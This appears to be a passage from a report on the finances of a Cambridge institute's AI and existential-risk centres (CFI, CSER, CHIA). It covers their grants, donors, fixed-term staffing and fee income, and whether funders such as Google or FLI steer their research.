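Most of the traceable money comes from outside the University of Cambridge, as grants and gifts to particular centres. The only known figure for the whole Institute is spending of about £6 million a year, which the University gave in a June 2026 advertisement for an Institute Manager. The University did not break that figure down by centre or say where the money comes from.

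As far as is known, the Institute has not published accounts of its own. The best substitute is the Cambridge University Reporter's *Financial Management Information for the year ended 31 July 2025* (2026), which contains unaudited figures, including spending by institution. It has a separate line for CFI but none for the Institute, CSER or CHIA, although the Institute had been open for twenty months when the financial year ended. It already includes a line for the University's new Bennett School of Public Policy, though that line is still empty.

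### What the University's figures show

CFI spent £3.82 million in 2024–25, according to the University of Cambridge. That was twice what the Faculty of Philosophy spent, and a professor in that faculty had led the bid to create CFI. Research grants and contracts accounted for 72% of CFI's spending, compared with 20% across the School of Arts and Humanities. No other institution in the School spent as much grant money.

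The centre's spending also grew, from £3.00 million in 2022–23 to £3.68 million in 2023–24, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Expenditure by Institution (summary) for Academic Group*. The following year, its grant spending fell slightly, while its ordinary departmental spending rose from £795,000 to just over £1 million. More teaching might explain the rise, but the figures classify spending by activity, so they do not show whether fees, gifts or the University's own funds paid for it.

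Subtracting CFI's £3.8 million from the Institute's £6 million leaves about £2.2 million for CSER, CHIA and any shared staff. This is only a rough guess, because the two figures are from different years and the University may book some of the other centres' costs under CFI, CRASSH or the School's own office.

The Institute's size relative to its School is also uncertain. In 2025 the University of Cambridge told job applicants that the School's eleven institutions had a total annual budget "in excess of £45million", which would make the Institute's share about 13%. But the School spent £59.0 million in 2024–25, which would make the share about 10%. Without research grants, the School's spending was £47.0 million, so the £45 million figure may exclude grants, or it may be an old figure copied from one advert to the next.

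The School depends on CFI far more for research than for anything else. CFI accounted for 23% of the School's grant spending in 2024–25 and about 2% of its other spending.

### CFI after the Leverhulme grant

Price described the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year, £10 million grant as CFI's core funding. The Trust had invited proposals for "bold, disruptive thinking", so it was paying for an ambitious centre rather than a fixed list of studies. The detailed terms of the grant are not public.

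The grant averaged £1 million a year, about a quarter of CFI's spending in 2024–25 or a sixth of the Institute's £6 million. The true shares were probably lower, because CFI's partners also benefited. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities and elsewhere. Cambridge also probably did not spend the same amount each year, and £1 million bought more in 2016 than it does now.

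CFI opened in October 2016, so the grant's ten years should have ended in October 2026, unless the Trust agreed to an extension. There is no known replacement. When the grant was announced, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the founders would try to build "longer-lasting funding on top of this", and they seem to have had some success. CFI's research income was £2.96 million in 2024–25, so even if £1 million came from Leverhulme, other funders must have provided nearly £2 million. The University does not break down CFI's research income by funder, so it is unclear how much came from research councils, the public bodies that fund much British research.

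The end of the grant is therefore unlikely to close CFI, but it could still hurt the centre. Project grants usually pay for a particular piece of research, whereas core funding can pay for a director, administrators and the months between projects. The University of Cambridge is looking for donors and companies to partner with CFI. The centre also has a small commercial income from services, which rose from £3,000 in 2023–24 to £116,000 in 2024–25.

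### CSER's donors

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has relied on private donors from the start. *CSER funding update new sponsors* reports that its early bid to the European Research Council ranked highly but failed in the final round. CSER also used the update to thank two donors, one who worked in finance and one who managed a New York investment fund. Their gifts were for a year of workshops, lectures, publicity, networking and applications for more funding.

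Larger sums came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. In 2015 it awarded £1 million jointly to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, using money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. According to CSER's *1 million grant for research into long term impact*, the grant was for policy and technical research on machine intelligence. It is not known how the two centres divided the money.

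In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published details of a $1 million grant to the University for CSER. FLI's support over the previous year had allowed CSER to fund its next Director for five years and, according to the grant summary, made Matthew Connelly's appointment possible. Connelly left long before the five years were over, and Cambridge then offered his successor a one-year contract, which is puzzling if much of the money remained. FLI may have tied its support to Connelly, or CSER may have spent it on something else, but neither has explained this publicly.

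CSER had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI, has supplied much of that fund's money. CSER's funders are therefore less independent of one another than they appear, although FLI has had other large donors, including Musk.

The only known contribution to CSER from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its part in the 2015 FLI grant. The £661,720 described in Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* went to a separate organisation, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge for students researching existential risks.

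The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, a newer funder with a narrower interest, is paying for a researcher to study how environmental problems could contribute to a global catastrophe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, an advert that closed in August 2026, says the funding ends on 30 September 2028 but gives no amount. A researcher who started in October 2026 would have two years of funding.

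In *Support us*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says that "none of this would be possible" without donors, and asks for money for workshops, visiting experts, public events and postdoctoral researchers.

### Google and CHIA

CHIA's only known large backer is Google, whose support began in late 2023. *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research*, from the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering, calls the grant "unrestricted", which normally means the recipient can decide how to spend it. But Google and the University named areas it would support, including robotics, healthcare and climate change. Some of the money was for PhD students from under-represented groups, according to ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI*, and Varsity reported that the wider agreement would support a postdoctoral fellowship.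 These may have been CHIA's own plans for the money rather than conditions set by Google. The amount is not public, so it is impossible to tell how much CHIA depends on the company.

### Does any of this money belong to the Institute?

All the outside grants described above were for a centre, and some predate the Institute.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust | CFI and its partner universities | £10 million | Ten years; CFI opened in October 2016 | A centre on the future of AI |
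| Future of Life Institute | CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | £1 million, shared | Awarded in 2015 | Research on the long-term effects of AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CSER | More than $200,000 | By June 2022 | Not known |
| Future of Life Institute | CSER | $1 million | Published in July 2023 | Support for CSER, including its Director |
| Google | CHIA | Not public | From late 2023 | Described as unrestricted |
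| Grantham Foundation | CSER | Not public | Until September 2028 | A post in environmental risk |

The University is the legal recipient of gifts like these, which is why FLI lists its 2023 grant under Cambridge's name. But if a donor gives money for CSER's research, the Institute cannot simply spend it on a course at CHIA. The Co-Directors are therefore not free to reallocate much of the £6 million budget that the Institute Manager oversees.

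No large gift to the Institute itself is known. The Institute might eventually attract such gifts through the School, which was recruiting a senior fundraiser in spring 2026 to secure six- and seven-figure donations. But the University of Cambridge's *Associate Director, Arts and Humanities* (2026) promotes the School's eight faculties and does not mention the Institute. The centres may have to compete with architecture, classics and music for the fundraiser's time.

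### Temporary money and temporary jobs

Jobs funded by fixed-term grants are usually fixed-term too. This affects CFI much more than the rest of its School, because in 2024–25 it charged 71% of its staff costs to research grants and contracts, compared with 17% across the School. Some grant-funded staff may have permanent contracts, but the centre has to keep finding new grants to pay them.

CSER has offered short contracts even for teaching, which is needed every year. The two lecturers were funded for four years "in the first instance", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024), and the Teaching Associate whom CSER sought in 2025 would get three years. This lets the University start a course without committing to pay the lecturers until they retire. Much of the risk falls on the lecturers, who have to build a new degree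 without knowing whether they will need another job. Staff at Cambridge had already complained about insecure contracts, which were among the grievances behind the strikes of 2022–23, according to the Cambridge University Reporter.

At the advertised salaries, the three teachers on the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience would together earn between about £126,000 and £161,000 a year, before pensions and other employment costs. CSER had to start hiring before the first students arrived, so it needed money before it had any fees. The Reporter of November 2023 records that Schools had drawn on a University fund for master's courses. CSER's course may have received help of this kind, or donors may have covered the early costs.

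An established master's course can provide steadier income than a grant, because new students pay fees each year and the course has no fixed end date. The Institute now offers four master's degrees, so a bad year for one would not necessarily be a bad year for all. PhDs are a less useful source of income because many doctoral students need scholarships and each one needs years of supervision.

Fee income can fall if applicants lose interest in AI ethics or find a cheaper course elsewhere, and a popular course needs more teachers. A centre also may not keep all the fees its students pay. No public breakdown shows how the University, the School and the centres divide the fees, or how much the Institute of Continuing Education receives for its part in the MSt in AI Ethics and Society.

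The University could also pay for permanent posts from the Chest, its central pool of general income. The University's Priorities Fund can support a new activity for a short time before the cost moves into the regular Chest budget. The fund would suit a new institute, but there is no evidence that this one has used it.

The Institute opened at a difficult time to ask the University for money. In 2022–23 the University's Council expected the core academic budget to run a cash deficit that year and the next, and recommended a plan to produce a modest surplus. The University's academic side reported a surplus of £199 million in 2024–25, before investment gains, but only after receiving £254 million from Cambridge University Press & Assessment. The University can afford to support a few small research centres, but the School has to decide whether to fund them permanently or use the money for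 other needs, such as replacing a lecturer who has left a faculty.

### Do funders steer the research?

Funders influence which subjects the centres study. CSER is recruiting an environmental researcher because the Grantham Foundation is willing to pay for one, and the 2015 FLI grant was specifically for work on AI. Such influence is common in universities, and a researcher can take money for a topic without letting the funder choose the conclusions. The greater danger is that academics will avoid criticising the few people who might pay for their next contract.

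Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, raised this problem in 2021. Their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that a narrow set of ideas dominated the study of existential risk, including the belief that humanity should use advanced technology to reach a vast and valuable future. When they published it, they wrote that colleagues had warned them that they and their institutions might lose future funding because of it. They wanted research groups to depend less on technology billionaires and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. They also wanted the largest funders broken up.

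Some people in the field replied that reviewers had disliked the paper's arguments, not its target, and that funders were willing to support critics. Both sides could be partly right. A funder may not intend to punish anyone, but a researcher on a two-year contract may still decide it is safer to keep quiet. This self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no record, such as a rejected application.

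CSER's later history partly supports the replies. When FLI described its $1 million grant in 2023, it highlighted CSER's work on extreme climate change and volcanic eruptions, although FLI is best known for its concern about AI. The papers it praised included *Climate Endgame*, whose lead author was Kemp. So at least one major funder in the field promoted a critic's work eighteen months after his complaint. But Kemp was already well known, and a junior researcher might not expect the same treatment.

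CHIA has a more conventional conflict of interest, because it studies what responsible AI should look like and has an unrestricted grant from Google, which sells AI products. Such a grant gives Google less control over individual projects than a contract would, but CHIA still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it wants the grant renewed. Publishing the grant's amount and terms would help outsiders judge how serious the conflict is.

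The University's Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs considers whether Cambridge should accept large or controversial gifts, including whether the source of the money could damage the University's reputation. This review can stop Cambridge from taking money from a disreputable donor. It is less suited to the problem that Cremer and Kemp described, because a centre's donors could all be respectable and still want much the same research.
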